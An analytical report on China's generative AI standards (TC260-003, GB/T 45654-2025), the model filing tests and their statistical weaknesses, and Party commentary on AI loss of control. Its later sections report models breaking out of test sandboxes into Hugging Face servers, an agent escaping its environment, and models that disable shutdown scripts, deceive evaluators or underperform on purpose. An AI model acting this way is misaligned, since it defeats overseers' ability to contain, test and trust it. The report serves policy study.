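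These rules did not tell engineers how to determine whether a particular model complied. On 29 February 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee issued TC260-003, which divided the duties in Article 4 into 31 risks and gave tests for them. Companies had to assess themselves against it and submit the results when filing. That April, Arcesati wrote in *Chinese Assessments of AI* that cumbersome legal obligations were becoming detailed specifications, partly to stop chatbots from giving politically undesirable information.

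Work on a full national standard was already under way. Peng Zhang's newsletter Geopolitechs reports that the drafting group presented its work to committee experts in August and September 2023 and got agreement to seek public comments in May 2024. The government issued the final standard on 25 April 2025.

TC260-003 and the later GB/T 45654-2025 list the same 31 risks, but TC260-003 puts them in a binding annex and GB/T 45654-2025 puts them in an annex for reference. The "T" in the later standard's number also marks it as recommended, not mandatory. In practice a company has little choice but to follow it, because the company needs the regulator's approval and the standard's introduction lists filing as one of the standard's purposes.

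The final 2025 standard also leaves out several rules from the earlier TC260-003. Under those rules, developers could not train on information that Chinese law requires them to block, had to steer models towards "positive" content, and could build on another company's model only if it had already been filed. The new standard also drops a brief warning about long-term risks, including AI that might copy itself. It adds checks for hidden backdoors in models and rules for models that run on a user's own device.

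The standard's title again raises the problem of how to translate *anquan*. The Chinese drafters chose "security", whereas CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, mostly uses "safety". CSET explains that the standard mainly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse. Neither English word would lead a reader to expect a test of loyalty to the political system.

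### The 31 risks

The standard sorts the risks into five groups, which follow the five duties in Article 4 closely.

| Group | Number of risks | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | subversion, harm to national security or image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, false and harmful information, other illegal content |
| Discrimination | 9 | ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health, other |
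| Commercial violations | 5 | intellectual property, business ethics, trade secrets, unfair competition, other |
| Violations of people's rights | 7 | physical and mental health, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy, personal information, other |
| Failure to meet the needs of specific services | 2 | inaccurate or unreliable content in uses such as medicine, finance and critical infrastructure |

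A compliance officer in Europe or America would recognise most of this. In introducing its translation of TC260-003, CSET notes that bias, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement are widely recognised risks, while the guidelines on China's political system and history are characteristic of a tightly censored internet. CSET goes further in its introduction to the May 2024 draft, where it describes the standard's primary purpose as preventing content the Party finds objectionable. But it includes pornography, bullying and copyright infringement in that content, and many governments that permit criticism of their rulers also restrict these.

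The first group's heading serves as a collective name for prohibited content. Under this scheme, an answer violates core socialist values if it contains pornography or calls for the overthrow of the socialist system. None of the group's eight entries mentions any of the twelve core socialist values, and the tests don't check whether a model encourages friendliness, dedication or democracy.

Neither "ideological security" nor "historical nihilism" appears in the measures, TC260-003 or the final standard. The closest match to Party doctrine is the entry on subverting state power and overthrowing the socialist system, which is almost word for word a description of an attack on political security. An unwelcome account of the Great Leap famine would have to fall under a vaguer entry, such as "harming the national image", which the standard does not define. The standard requires each provider to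 write its own procedures and criteria for recognising the 31 risks, so providers have to guess what the regulator would count as a violation.

China Media Project examined sample questions that were marketed as a supplement to the standard and that a body involved in drafting it had helped to write. The questions treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and Taiwan's democratisation as "undermining national unity". They also allow academic research or public art to count as extremism. A provider following them would fail answers that the standard's wording does not clearly prohibit.

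### Filing a model, step by step

A guide from the Guangzhou city government sets out the procedure for a model that needs full filing:

1. The company notifies the provincial internet regulator and obtains the form.
2. It prepares documents according to the form and the points for assessment.
3. It assesses the model internally and sets up test accounts.
4. It gives the documents and accounts to the provincial regulator.
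5. Provincial officials review the documents and test the model. If it fails, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and tries again.
6. The national regulator repeats the review. It issues a filing number if satisfied, and otherwise the company has to start again.

The company has to give officials its safety assessment, labelling rules, blocked keywords and test questions, along with accounts for using the model with and without its added content controls. Officials can then tell whether the model has learned to avoid a subject or depends on a filter. The standard makes a similar distinction by defining "model-generated content" as the model's unprocessed output.

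Under TC260-003, a company assessing itself needed three signatures on the report, from its legal representative, the person in charge of the whole assessment and the person in charge of the legal part of the assessment. A company could admit that it had not met a requirement, explain why and describe how it planned to meet it. The overall result would then be "partly meets the requirements", which did not automatically prevent the company from filing under TC260-003.

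Before training a model, the provider samples each data source and must reject it if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", meaning mainly that it contains any of the risks in the first four groups. The provider samples the data again after collecting it. A source can be an entire web domain, so if the provider sampled 1,000 pages from a news site and judged that 60 of them incited separatism, it would have to reject the whole site.

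The provider then filters all the remaining data. It can use a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, with at least 200 for each risk under core socialist values and 100 for each kind of discrimination. A list that catches a separatist pamphlet may also catch a police textbook on separatism, so the standard also allows classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into categories, and checks by people.

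The standard sets no quota for Chinese text, though Party writers who blame the foreign corpus might have expected one. A provider using data from outside mainland China, which CSET notes includes data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, but no ratio is specified. Under the standard, the content of the data matters more than its language.

During training, safety must be one of the main criteria for judging the model's answers. Workers who label examples receive training in the law and the rules and must pass an assessment. At least one reviewer must approve every label meant to make the model safer. These requirements make the 31 risks part of post-training as well as the final examination.

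That examination uses three banks of questions. The main one has at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 on each risk in the first two groups and 20 on each of the others. It must cover every language and medium the service supports, and the provider should update it every month. Here are the sample sizes and pass marks in the 2025 standard:

| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
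|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each medium | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each medium | 98% acceptable |
| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions from the main bank | 90% acceptable |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions from the main bank | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | at least 95% refused |
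| Questions the model must answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | no more than 5% refused |

The 5 percent limit on bad material in a data source and the 90 percent mark are both in the body of the standard. The other figures in the table are in an annex of reference methods.

A model could do well on the main test by declining every awkward question, because a refusal contains no subversion or separatism. The last bank prevents this with questions the model must answer, on China's political system, history, ethnic groups, and heroes and martyrs, among other subjects. The developer therefore has to produce acceptable answers on some of the subjects that matter most to the Party. The bank of questions that the model should refuse covers the first two groups of risks. The body of the standard requires models to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal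 content, and to answer everything else.

### What a 90 percent pass mark can detect

Suppose a company tests its model on 1,000 questions from the main bank. A pass mark of 90 percent allows 100 unacceptable answers. If the model's true rate of acceptable answers is 88 percent, the expected number of unacceptable answers is 120.

Chance could still bring the number of failures down from the expected 120 to 100. If the questions come from a very large bank and each answer has an independent 12 percent chance of failing, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.12 × 0.88), or about 10.3. A result of 100 is nearly two standard deviations better than expected, so the model would pass about 3 percent of the time. A model with a true failure rate of exactly 10 percent would pass slightly more than half the time, and one with a rate of 8 percent would pass about 99 percent of the time. The test therefore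 separates poor models from adequate ones quite well.

A small question bank makes a substandard model even less likely to pass. If the bank has only 2,000 questions and the model always fails the same 240, a sample of 1,000 includes half the bank, and the chance of passing falls well below 1 percent. Repeated attempts raise the chance of passing. With a large bank, a model that passes 88 percent of questions would have roughly a 40 percent chance of passing at least one of 20 tests with fresh questions, and the standard sets no limit on how often a company can test its own model.

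An overall score can also hide a complete failure on one subject. In a main bank of the minimum size, 50 questions on subversion would put about 25 in the sample. A model could fail all 25 and lose only 2.5 percentage points. The refusal test has the same weakness. If 20 of its 500 questions concern subversion, a sample of 300 will include about 12 of them. A model that answered all 12 but refused the rest would score 96 percent. The standard sets no separate pass mark for any risk, however important the Party considers it. Officials using the test accounts could still find such a failure.

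The result also depends on who writes the questions. The standard sets the number of questions for each risk but not their difficulty, so easy questions would produce a high score. It also encourages companies to use a bank of risky questions to improve the model, but does not require them to keep those questions out of the final test, where they would make the model look safer than it is. Most users are not trying to provoke the model, so a score of 90 percent does not mean that one in ten ordinary conversations goes wrong.

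A test of this size will probably miss rare answers. If a model insults a national leader once in 10,000 answers, a sample of 1,000 has less than a 10 percent chance of including the insult, and even then the insult would count as only one of 100 permitted failures. The article insulting Mao that was so costly for iFlytek would hardly have affected its model's score.

The test measures only partly whether answers are true. Under the standard, developers should make answers conform better to "scientific common sense and mainstream perception", and these could conflict on a question about the famine. An answer with an accurate death toll could fail, while a false statement that flattered the Party would count against the model only if the person checking it recognised it as false and harmful.

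CSET doubts that the government can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. Under the standard, companies should conduct a new internal assessment after every major update, and a company that updates its model every few weeks has a reason to rush the assessment.

### Changes in 2026

Enforcement became more visible in 2026. In April the Cyberspace Administration began a campaign against misuse of AI, with unfiled models among its first targets. According to the July 2026 *AI Monthly* from the Beijing law firm Merits & Tree, officials took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products in the first phase, removed over six million pieces of illegal information, and took down nine open-source datasets. Huawei added a filing check to its app store, so an unfiled product may not reach users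 even if no inspector notices it.

Filing also spread to AI services that run on phones. On 15 July the regulator announced that seven had completed it, including Apple's and Samsung's. Foreign companies can therefore offer generative AI in China through the same procedure. Rules for AI companions and other humanlike services took effect the same day, but they deal mainly with emotional dependence, privacy and the protection of children and older people.

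By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration's notice of 20 November. Another 955 had completed registration (登记), a lighter procedure for products that call someone else's filed model and so depend on that model's political testing. Local regulators handle registration, and the Guangzhou guide does not require a safety assessment report for it.

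On 3 July the regulator published a revised draft of its general rules for internet services. Article 3 would require both providers and regulators to uphold the Party's leadership and follow core socialist values. According to the business news outlet Yicai, the draft's new section on AI would forbid companies from using algorithms to disrupt online opinion or evade supervision. Later in July, China's planning agency promised to speed up work on an AI law.

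The Standardization Administration of China (2026) has also ordered work on 29 mandatory standards, including one on the basic safety of AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Unlike GB/T 45654-2025, that standard will be formally mandatory.

### Did Party commentary lead to the rules?

The known articles cannot have prompted the interim measures, and most came too late to influence TC260-003. The Study Times article linking AI to historical nihilism appeared in January 2025, about 17 months after the measures took effect and almost a year after TC260-003 listed the 31 risks. Li Chunyan's advice to propaganda officials probably dates from January 2024, also after the measures. The relevant pieces on Qiushi Online are all from 2026.

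As far as their known contents show, none of them explains the 31 risks or the filing tests either. Other articles in Qiushi or Study Times may well do so, since both publications explain policy to officials. An article from early 2023 could also have called for binding rules, but showing that it influenced the measures would require evidence, such as a drafter citing it or a distinctive proposal reappearing in the measures.

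The rules' origins in internet law are better documented. TC260-003 takes its definition of "illegal and unhealthy information" from regulations of December 2019, which list 11 illegal and nine unhealthy types of content. Officials were therefore applying existing censorship categories to a new source of text. The two technical documents were drafted mostly by research institutes, universities and technology companies, including Alibaba and Baidu. Neither document lists a Party school or Party journal among its drafters. DeepSeek helped draft the 2025 standard, which is a test for its own models.

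An official question-and-answer text on the interim measures gives, as the first reason for them, carrying out instructions from Xi and the Party's central leadership. It quotes Xi telling the Politburo to value the development of artificial general intelligence, encourage innovation and guard against risks. The problems it lists are false information, violations of personal information rights, data security, and bias and discrimination. It does not list ideology, although the measures put core socialist values first.

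Xi's instruction to keep algorithms under "mainstream values" came four years before the measures. Regulators and Party writers could both have been following instructions like that one, which would explain why their concerns overlap even if neither group persuaded the other.

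## What do Qiushi and Study Times say about losing control of AI?

The tests in China's standard for generative AI check a model's training data and its answers, so a system could pass all of them and still break into someone else's computers. Party writers discuss control over AI systems themselves, but they use the same few words, such as 失控 ("loss of control") and 可控 ("controllable"), for at least three different situations.

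| Situation | What goes wrong | Can people still stop the system? | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrendered judgment | People let algorithms decide for them | Yes, but they may no longer think of doing so | education, ethics rules, ways to challenge a decision |
| Mistakes and misuse | An AI agent does damage by error, or because someone tells it to | Usually, once they notice | testing, limited permissions, penalties for misuse |
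| Action beyond human direction | A capable system pursues a goal by means its operators forbade or never foresaw | Perhaps not | isolation, monitoring, a reliable way to shut it down |

Loss of control in the strict sense can occur only when an AI acts beyond human direction. It also requires different remedies, since teaching the public to doubt algorithms does nothing to contain an agent that has found a vulnerability in a company's network.

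A limited search of news collections found an article devoted to AI systems acting beyond human direction on Qiushi's website, Qiushi Online, but none in Study Times or the printed Qiushi. The search returned only material from 2026 and did not cover 2023 to 2025, so either publication may have printed one in those years.

### Wen Ping on keeping technology a tool

Qiushi's fullest known statement on whether people or AI should be master is a short commentary, *Let Technology Forever Remain a Tool of Humans*, by Wen Ping (2026). Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, translated the text and says Wen Ping is a pen name used for commentaries. Sinocism dates the text 15 July 2026, while Qiushi's website gives 16 July, the day issue 14 was published.

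Wen Ping starts from three worries: people may stop judging for themselves and defer to an algorithm's output, their work may shrink to labelling data and serving an optimised process, and they may be unable to tell real text, images and video from generated ones. Wen Ping blames a belief that algorithms can and should direct business, society and the design of institutions, and calls this belief another echo of "Western instrumental rationalism", the habit of judging everything by its efficiency.

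Wen Ping draws on Marx to answer that belief. In this reading, a machine is human ability turned into an object, which extends what people can do and frees their labour. It should not be "alienated" into a power over them. Marx used "alienation" to describe people's own products confronting them as a hostile force. Wen Ping argues that however complex a model becomes, it remains stored human labour and an extension of human intellect.

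Marx used this idea to describe something that had already happened. He wrote in *Capital* that in the factory the machine makes use of the worker, and he blamed capitalist ownership of machines. Wen Ping leaves out ownership and uses the idea to give advice about attitudes and rules. The Fudan scholar Liu Weibing stays closer to Marx, arguing that people who feel ruled by machines are really ruled by capital. Liu's argument would also raise awkward questions about China's private AI companies.

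Even if AI is essentially stored human labour, that doesn't settle how it will behave. A dam is stored human labour too, and it can burst. A month earlier, Yang Jianlei had used almost the same sentence about stored labour in Red Flag Manuscript and drawn a stronger conclusion from it. Yang treats panic about machines replacing people as a misunderstanding that could lead to strategic misjudgment, and wants to dispel the myth that AI is a kind of subject. But Yang also writes that machines have evolved from passive tools into "active collaborative agents" that perceive and decide. If so, calling them tools gives little reassurance, because a system can take a harmful step that nobody ordered without having consciousness or a will of its own.

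Most of Wen Ping's examples are of people giving up their own judgment, which Wen Ping calls the loss of human subjectivity. People come to describe their own growth in "parameters", know each other through "user profiles", and weigh friendships by what they put in and get out.

One passage by Wen Ping describes the danger of unaccountable power exercised through AI, although it could be mistaken for a warning about AI taking over. Wen's "deeper danger" is that AI will decide who gets information, resources and opportunities, while the public can neither understand nor challenge its decisions. People would cease to be "masters of technology" and become data points in a giant testing ground. In this scenario the public has lost control, but the companies or government offices running the system still have it and could switch the system off.

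The proposed remedies fit that reading:

- **Laws** should set clear rules for data collection, algorithmic decisions and the evaluation of models.
- **Ethics reviews** should cover a technology from research through release to everyday use, so that people can trace its workings, explain them and hold someone responsible.
- **Companies** should face penalties when misuse harms the public or undermines people's standing as subjects.
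- **Public education** should help people understand algorithms and resist their recommendations.

An ethics review during research could in principle catch a system likely to escape its operators' control. But Wen Ping doesn't say what reviewers should look for, and doesn't propose isolating systems, monitoring agents or having a way to shut them down.

Near the end, Wen Ping quotes Xi's remark on 8 July 2026, at a joint meeting for the national science awards, China's two leading academies and its science association, that the "double-edged sword" effect of AI and other frontier technologies was increasingly apparent. Xi called for closer tracking of new technologies, stronger governance, and science that is "safe and controllable" and benefits the people. He didn't specify a danger. Wen Ping uses the remark to support a conclusion about human feeling, thought and creativity remaining AI's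 master, but an official worried about cyberattacks or dependence on American chips could also have quoted it. Sheehan found that "controllable" long referred mainly to sovereign control over technology, which is another reason not to read too much into "safe and controllable".

Two other texts from 2026 are similar to Wen Ping's. Qiushi Online's commentary of 19 July repeats Xi's call for AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable", then says that machines can help people compare options but can't decide for them what is fair or take responsibility for the result. Zhang Donggang, writing about the social sciences in Study Times in May, fears that scholars who depend on algorithms will lose their subjectivity. Neither text describes a system that its operators can't stop.

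### Sun Maosong and the porcelain shop

Sun Maosong, executive vice dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, gave Qiushi's readers a more technical account of what can go wrong. Manoj's newsletter issue *Deep Dive into Qiushi's Latest Edition* includes a long English extract from Sun's article on generative AI and knowledge production. Manoj gives no issue number, but says the edition opened with Xi's speech to the Politburo on future industries. Xinhua's *Xi's article on developing future industries to be published* (2026) and the heading of the translated speech, *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (Xi, 2026), both place the speech in the year's 11th issue, which Xinhua said was due on 1 June. Sun's article therefore appeared on 1 June 2026, six weeks before Wen Ping's.

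Sun is enthusiastic about language models. Sun argues that human beings were the only "subject" in every earlier change in how people produced knowledge, from clay tablets to the internet, and that the machine is now a second. Sun puts the word in quotation marks and later insists that people must remain the subject and core. Even so, this view differs from Wen Ping's, in which AI is simply a tool. Qiushi printed the two articles only three issues apart, so its editors don't seem to hold writers to a single theory of what AI is.

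The main technical problem in Sun's account is hallucination, in which a model produces false information. Sun calls it innate, because language models work with probabilities, and adds that it is hard to predict when or how a model will go wrong. In a chatbot, the result is a false sentence that a careful reader may catch, but the problem becomes more serious once the model can act.

Sun's example is OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building agents that is nicknamed "the Lobster" and became popular worldwide in early 2026. Its "brain" is a language model, which uses various "skills" to carry out tasks. Sun writes that giving such a system the power to act is like catching mice in a porcelain shop, where even a careful hunter will probably break something.

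Arithmetic supports the comparison. If an agent gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. Most mistakes would do little harm, and a good agent corrects some of them, but an agent that can delete files or send money can do serious harm with one mistake.

Based on this passage, Sun's article belongs under mistakes and misuse. The hunter in the porcelain shop is clumsy but still trying to do what the owner asked, and the owner can stop the hunter. Sun doesn't discuss an agent that works around its owner's restrictions.

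Much of the article is about people surrendering their judgment to AI. Sun expects the best models to attract the most users, whose data will then improve those models. A single model could come to seem like the only "wise person". The internet let many people speak to many others. With one dominant model, knowledge might again flow from a single source to a mass audience, as it did in the age of print and television, but the source would be a machine. The comparison is interesting in a Party journal because the Party built its own propaganda system on this kind of one-way communication.

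Sun also worries about sameness. A model tends to produce what is most probable given its training text, which favours common views over individual ones. Sun cites research finding that generative AI makes individual writers more creative but their collective work less diverse. If a thousand writers take suggestions from one model, each may get a better idea, but many of them will get similar ideas.

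Manoj sees a fear of losing "cognitive autonomy" in these passages and adds a more practical worry. People who let a model do their reading and writing skip the work through which they absorb knowledge, so they never develop the judgment they need to use the model well.

Sun warns that AI must never "let the guest usurp the host's place" (反客为主) in answer to a question about how people and machines should share the work of producing and spreading knowledge. Out of context, the phrase sounds like a warning about machines seizing power.

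### A phrase in the same issue's editorial

Qiushi published *How Future Industries Will Shape the Future of Industrial Development* (2026) in the same issue as Sun's article. In it, the journal's editorial department explains Xi's speech. It has more authority than Sun's signed article but says much less about losing control.

As Manoj translates a passage on regulation, the editors want officials to set firm limits but still let companies experiment, and they list "technology spinning out of control" (技术失控) among the risks to prevent. The editors mention gene editing and brain-computer interfaces alongside AI in that passage, and the article as a whole also covers nuclear fusion, quantum technology and 6G networks. They could have meant an AI system, an engineered organism, or an industry growing too fast for its regulators to follow.

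The phrase therefore doesn't clearly refer to any one of the three situations. But it shows that by June 2026 Qiushi's editors considered loss of control an ordinary item in a list of technological risks. They gave far more space to the danger that China would miss its chance to lead these industries.

### How Qiushi Online responded to the break-ins

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a cybersecurity test and into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. On 24 July, Qiushi Online published Zhong Yan's (2026) commentary *Who Takes the Blame If AI Gets Out of Control?*, which opens by saying that something people had long worried about had finally happened.

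In Zhong Yan's account of the incident, OpenAI researchers had relaxed their models' safety restrictions to measure how complex a cyberattack the models could carry out, but still did not allow them direct access to the internet. The models used a security flaw to escape their isolated environment and get online. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, got into its servers and searched them extensively. Zhong Yan compares them to an exam candidate who climbs out of the exam room and ransacks the teacher's office for the answers.

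Zhong Yan explains how AI could act beyond human direction with a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a powerful AI told only to make as many paperclips as possible uses all of Earth's resources to do so. The AI has no malice toward people but removes whatever gets in its way. Zhong Yan concludes that even if every sentence in an exchange with an AI is safe, its actions as a whole may not be, because it can combine hundreds or thousands of small operations in ways its designers never imagined.

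Sun Maosong describes an agent that does harm when one of its steps goes wrong, while Zhong Yan describes how the result can be disastrous even if every step succeeds. A more accurate model would therefore reduce the risk Sun describes but might increase the one Zhong Yan describes.

Zhong Yan quotes both sides on how likely loss of control is. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, put the chance of complete loss of control at 10 to 20 percent at a Shanghai conference in 2025. Elon Musk has warned that AI could threaten human survival. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replies that people who fear a takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. Zhong Yan sides with Hinton and Musk, writing that a growing number of people consider loss of control a "real" risk and no longer science fiction. LeCun's objection also does little to counter the paperclip argument, which doesn't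 depend on a machine wanting power for its own sake.

It is unclear whether the Hugging Face break-in was itself a loss of control. The models did something their operators had forbidden, but nothing in Zhong Yan's account suggests that they resisted being shut down. A later case is clearer, because people lost the ability to direct an agent for a time before regaining it. Hu Dingkun's (2026) *With Loss-of-Control Incidents Frequent, Does AI Need to Slow Down?* describes an OpenAI agent that was trying to identify the author of a blog post on 20 September. When its search tool failed, it found a flaw in its closed environment and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI said that its monitoring system raised the highest alarm within 12 minutes, that human reviewers stepped in three minutes later, and that they ended the training task after two and a half hours.

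Zhong Yan is less convincing about the political cause. The commentary faults the European Union for regulation that holds back innovation and the United States for leaving AI to the market, and presents the break-in as proof of where the American approach leads. But the immediate cause was a flaw in how a deliberately dangerous test was isolated. Although stricter American law might have required better isolation, Zhong Yan doesn't cite a rule that would have, or show that Chinese companies isolate their tests better.

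Zhong Yan's recommendations address the problem more directly than Wen Ping's. Zhong Yan wants leading companies to proceed cautiously and put guardrails on their most advanced models. Zhong Yan also wants clear limits on what agents may decide and do, and wants people to be able to trace their behaviour. The article does not propose slowing development or refusing to use AI, and it ends by opposing countries that stretch the idea of national security or place their own security above that of others.

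Zhong Yan's commentary shows that editors at Qiushi's website were willing to publish a warning about loss of control, roughly as AI safety researchers use the term. There is no sign that the commentary appeared in the printed journal.

Two later items on the website are less substantial. The text accompanying a video of 8 September, *How to Stay Safe in the Age of Agents* (2026), gives two popular explanations of the Hugging Face incident, that AI had "awakened" and that OpenAI had staged it for publicity. It then introduces a guest, Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360. On 1 December the website reposted Zhang Hongshi's People's Daily article, which names both "system loss of control" (系统失控) and malicious misuse as dangers to public safety. Zhang doesn't define the phrase or mention the break-ins, but wants high-risk systems to have close monitoring, audit records and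 a human backstop, along with regular emergency drills. Those measures would help against both an ordinary fault and an agent acting beyond its instructions.

The search found nothing in Study Times about the July incident. It also found no response in either publication to later incidents, including those in which models from the American company Anthropic entered outside systems during cybersecurity tests.

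Other official newspapers discussed the subject in more detail. In the People's Daily commentary *Steering the Swift Horse of AI*, Meng Fanzhe (2026) wrote on 6 August that models had carried out every step of an intrusion without instructions. Meng then drew a lesson favourable to China. Safety restrictions had prevented several closed models from helping to analyse the attack, so Hugging Face's engineers used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, on their own machines. This is a fair point about defence, but Meng does not mention that a developer cannot recall an open model from someone who uses it to attack.

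The most careful treatment came from Hu Naying (2026), in *A Warning from AI's Overreach*, published by Xinhua Daily Telegraph on 28 October. Hu works on AI safety governance at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. In the institute's own tests, some advanced models attacked real systems without authorisation under particular conditions. Hu distinguishes three causes: people who deliberately mislead a model, models that look for a forbidden route to their goal, and badly set-up environments. Hu judges that the incidents do not prove that AI is generally out of control, let alone conscious. But some models carried on after recognising a risk, and others deceived their supervisors. Hu advises disconnecting a model from the internet rather than relying on an instruction not to use it.

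### Where ideological security comes in

Sun Maosong's article is the only one of these texts that mentions ideological security. It is the first known article in Qiushi itself to connect AI training text with ideological security, and the earlier search of the journal's website for such articles missed it. Sun writes that the internet text used for training contains human prejudices and misconceptions, which the models acquire. Sun also cites a survey suggesting that by March 2026 AI was producing about as many online articles as people were, but warns that the sample was too small. Readers may not notice which articles come from a machine, and the articles may influence them without their realizing it. Sun says that without governance, the trend could affect ideological security, as well as ethics, academic honesty and intellectual property.

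This is a mild version of the argument about training data. Sun blames human prejudice in general, not Western text, and doesn't use the 1.3 percent figure or accuse any foreign power. Sun puts ideological security first in a list of possible consequences but doesn't explain it further. Sun also warns about OpenClaw in the same paragraph, and so evidently saw no conflict between worrying about what AI leads people to believe and worrying about what an agent might break.

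Wen Ping's commentary is ideological in another way. It defends Marxism and Chinese tradition against a Western habit of thinking about AI, quoting the *Book of Changes* on the difference between the Way and mere implements, and Confucius on why a gentleman should not resemble a utensil. But it doesn't claim that models pass on foreign values through their answers.

No known article in either publication discusses ideological security together with loss of control in the strict sense. Zhong Yan's discussion of action beyond human direction does not address the Party's beliefs. The Study Times article on historical nihilism, as far as Mittelstaedt's summary shows, deals with what AI may lead people to believe about the past, not with systems acting on their own.

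Xi's speech at the World AI Conference on 17 July comes closer to combining the two subjects. Zhang Hongshi quotes him calling for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent misuse and keep AI "always under human control". Xi mentions misuse and human control separately, which suggests he meant more by control than stopping criminals. He also called for the common values of humanity to shape the values of AI. He treated a system's values and people's control over it as parts of one policy, although the values he named are diplomatic ones rather than the Party's ideology.

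## Does the ideological concern push aside the concern about loss of control?

China's regulators test every public chatbot for political content, but the filing rules contain no comparable test of whether a system would resist its operators. One possible explanation is that political control draws effort away from work on loss of control. Another is that officials handle the two dangers separately, and each gets more or less attention for its own reasons. Officials might also be merging them into a single task of keeping AI "safe and controllable".

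| Hypothesis | What it predicts over time | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Political requirements grow while work on loss of control stalls or shrinks | Both grow together |
| Coexistence | Each changes in response to its own events, through its own documents and tests | The same people revise both at once, under one heading |
| Merging | One vocabulary, one set of institutions and eventually one set of tests cover both | The two stay in separate chapters and separate tests |

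The priority given to political content does not prove that it has displaced work on loss of control, because one concern can receive more attention than another without taking any from it. Showing displacement would require comparing the amount of work on loss of control over several years, and even that would catch only the obvious cases. If that work has grown, but would have grown faster without the political work, the record will look much like coexistence.

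The ideological concern and the concern about loss of control are easy to merge because the Chinese term for "loss of control" (失控) can describe both. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing. It distinguishes between a thing that stops working according to set rules or people's wishes and a thing that people can no longer operate and manage. A chatbot that endorses Taiwanese independence is out of control in the first sense because it breaks the rules, although its operator can still switch it off.

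### What changed between 2024 and 2026

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the best series for a comparison over time. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has published a version every September since 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. The committee also wrote TC260-003, the first set of tests for chatbots.

| Date | Document | Political content | Control of the system | Force |
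|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | TC260-003 | 31 risks, with tests | A brief warning, with no test | Companies used it for compulsory filing |
| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | Management of generative AI, in the chapter on culture | Supervision of AI *anquan*, in the chapter on national security | Directs officials, not companies |
| September 2024 | Framework 1.0 | Threats to ideological security, "cognitive warfare" | Future AI competing with people for control | Guidance |
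| April 2025 | GB/T 45654-2025 | The same 31 risks, with tests | Warning removed | Recommended, but needed in practice for filing |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session | Not singled out in the published summary | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Directs officials |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | Threats to ideological security | A sudden leap in AI's intelligence, emergency shutdown | Guidance |
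| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | Illegal output caused by hostile prompts or bad training data | Models that resist shutdown, deceive testers or enter real systems | Guidance |

The strongest evidence that the ideological concern pushes aside the concern about loss of control is a change made in April 2025. TC260-003 had warned about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and the national standard that followed dropped this warning but kept the political tests. But the government issued that standard on 25 April, the same day Xi told a Politburo study session that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. He called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI would be "safe, reliable and controllable". Five months later, Framework 2.0 discussed loss of control at greater length than any earlier official text.

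The drafters therefore seem more likely to have moved the subject to another document than to have lost interest in it. The move still mattered, because a company preparing to file has to work through the standard and can ignore the Framework. It removed little practical protection, though, because the old warning had no test or pass mark.

The Third Plenum decision of July 2024 best fits the view that the two concerns coexist. In the chapter on culture, the Central Committee called for better mechanisms to develop and manage generative AI, alongside instructions on news, propaganda and online opinion. It put the supervision of AI *anquan* three chapters later, under national security, in a passage on public safety that Sheehan interprets as concerning large-scale threats. But the decision does not mention loss of control, and political security is also a branch of national security. The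 separation shows that the leadership saw more than one AI problem, but it does not show exactly what the other problem was.

#### From a distant possibility to a list of incidents

TC260 released the first Framework on 9 September 2024 with its own English translation, which SESEC, a European standards project, reproduced in *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). The Framework lists loss of control last among its risks, under ethics, as something that might happen one day. It does not rule out that future AI could obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

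In version 2.0 the drafters added that AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence before doing these things. They also made "trusted application, preventing loss of control" one of the principles for the whole document. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, point to a new appendix that starts with loss of control and calls for people to keep the final decision at critical stages. The drafters also proposed "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations. They introduced a way of grading risks by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* treats this grading as one of version 2.0's two main changes.

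By 2026 loss of control had become a leading concern. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists it among the safety risks of models themselves, alongside false output and weak safeguards. Models may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around protections, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities and refuse instructions. The framework cites reports of models that rewrote or disabled their shutdown scripts, performed worse on purpose once they recognised a test, or broke out of isolated environments into real systems to improve their scores.

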